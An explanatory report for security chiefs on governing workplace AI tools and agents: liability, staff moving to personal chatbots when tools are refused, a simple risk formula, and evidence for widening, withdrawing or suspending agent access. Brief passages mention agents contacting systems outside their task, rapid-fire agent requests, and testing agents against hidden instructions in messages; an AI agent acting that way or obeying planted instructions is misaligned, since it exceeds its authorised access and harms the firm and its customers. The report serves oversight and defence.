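Trellix sells security software and benefits if CISOs feel exposed. That matters less for the questions about worry, which only CISOs can answer, than for the headline finding that 95% of companies had an insider incident, of any severity, linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system. Among companies that reported insider incidents, people caused 72% of them on average, mostly through carelessness. *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), from another vendor, Splunk, found a similar level of worry, with 78% of 650 CISOs concerned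 about their liability for security incidents.

The two best-known US cases on security chiefs' liability concerned what they had hidden or said about security, not which employees had access to a tool. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after a data breach. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over statements about the company's security, lost most of its claims in 2024 and dropped the rest in 2025. A CISO can't rule out liability, but a dated record of the advice given, the decision and who made it would help in most disputes.

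### Does refusal drive staff to personal accounts?

The main objection to restricting AI tools is that staff will use personal accounts instead, where the company sees nothing. Nearly half of the workplace AI conversations in LayerX's data already take place under personal identities. This objection is plausible, but the evidence is mostly from surveys and interviews, which don't show what would have happened without the restriction.

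Bans don't stop everyone. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose companies prohibited generative AI. It also describes three participants who used AI on a personal laptop to avoid using it on a company device. Blind and low-vision professionals may have more to lose from a ban than most staff, since some rely on AI to keep up with sighted colleagues.

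The best evidence that blocking can work comes from a single organization. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Only one operator reported no unapproved AI use, which it attributed to early, comprehensive blocking. But its managers had little way of knowing what staff did on their own phones.

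Supplying an approved tool is not enough either, since participants in the same study reported that unapproved use continued afterwards. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. They may have preferred the public tool, or the approved one may have lacked something they needed.

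The wording of a policy may matter less than companies expect. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work and found no sign that the type of policy affected their use. But the survey left out anyone whom a ban had kept from using ChatGPT, and the data dates from around early 2024, when few companies had an approved version.

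Warnings are a milder option, and some experimental evidence supports them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students were less likely to disclose sensitive information to a simulated ChatGPT when a privacy panel appeared as they typed. Employees with a deadline might pay less attention to the panel. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings in the real ChatGPT and Claude, but participants saw them for only about a week, which is too short to show whether people start to ignore them. That system also sent conversations to another model for analysis, which could expose them to one more supplier.

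None of these studies compared blocking, warning and supplying a tool among similar staff. Until someone does, a company can at least work out how much use would have to move for a refusal to backfire. Suppose each use of the approved tool carries a risk *r*, the same use on a personal account carries *k* × *r*, and refusal moves a share *d* of the uses to personal accounts. Refusal reduces the total risk only if

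*d* × *k* < 1.

If using a personal account is four times as risky as using the company's tool, refusing a capability reduces risk only if staff move fewer than a quarter of those uses to personal accounts. They might well move more than a quarter of their document summarizing, because any public chatbot can do it. The company should therefore provide an approved tool for such work and use warnings for doubtful cases.

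If a company refuses to let staff use an AI agent that can write to the customer database, few would switch to a personal chatbot for that work, because it has no connection to the database. Refusing access is therefore much more effective for powerful agents than for ordinary chat. The exception is an agent that staff install on a work laptop, which may be able to reach whatever the laptop can. Microsoft (2026) offers some customers a way to find one such agent, OpenClaw, on Windows devices and block common ways of running it.

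### Evidence for widening or withdrawing access

A department should get more access when its current access has worked under realistic tests and a fair comparison has shown a benefit. For example, the head of support may want the agent to send replies without approval. If reviewers check 300 replies in a row and find no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But at 1,000 replies a day, a 1% rate would still mean ten bad replies daily. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 replies without finding a serious error to suggest a rate below 0.1%.

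The firm should plant some faulty drafts among those replies to check that the reviewers catch them. It should also test the agent on messages with hidden instructions, since ordinary traffic may not contain any. If the agent passes, the firm could first remove the approval requirement only for replies without attachments.

Heavy use and a lack of alarms are weak evidence for more access, and a new model version calls for new tests.

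A firm should remove some access even when nothing has gone wrong. If nobody has used a capability for 90 days, the firm can remove it with little disruption. It should also review approved access when the product changes. Google's Workspace Studio could at first draft an email but not send one by itself. In August 2026 Google added steps that let it act for users, so an approval from July may have covered much less than the product can do now. Administrators can turn off individual steps, which are on by default (Google, *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters*, 2026).

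Other events justify suspending access before anyone knows the cause. These include an alarm from a planted secret, a breach at the supplier, an agent contacting a system outside its task, and logs that suddenly stop. The suspension should be as narrow as is safe, because people will act sooner if a false alarm disrupts less work. Google, for example, lets administrators remove one flow's access to Drive without stopping the others.

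Software should make the initial decision where it can. Respondents to the Trellix survey said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. An agent working at the pace of the one in the Trajectory Labs test could make about 180,000 requests in those fifteen hours.

Changing a role is also too slow to stop an agent that is already running, because the change can take up to five minutes to take effect in ChatGPT and fifteen in Claude. The CISO's team therefore needs a way to revoke the agent's credentials directly in the database or email system, and should practise using it. The department head can then ask for the access back, explaining what went wrong and what has changed.
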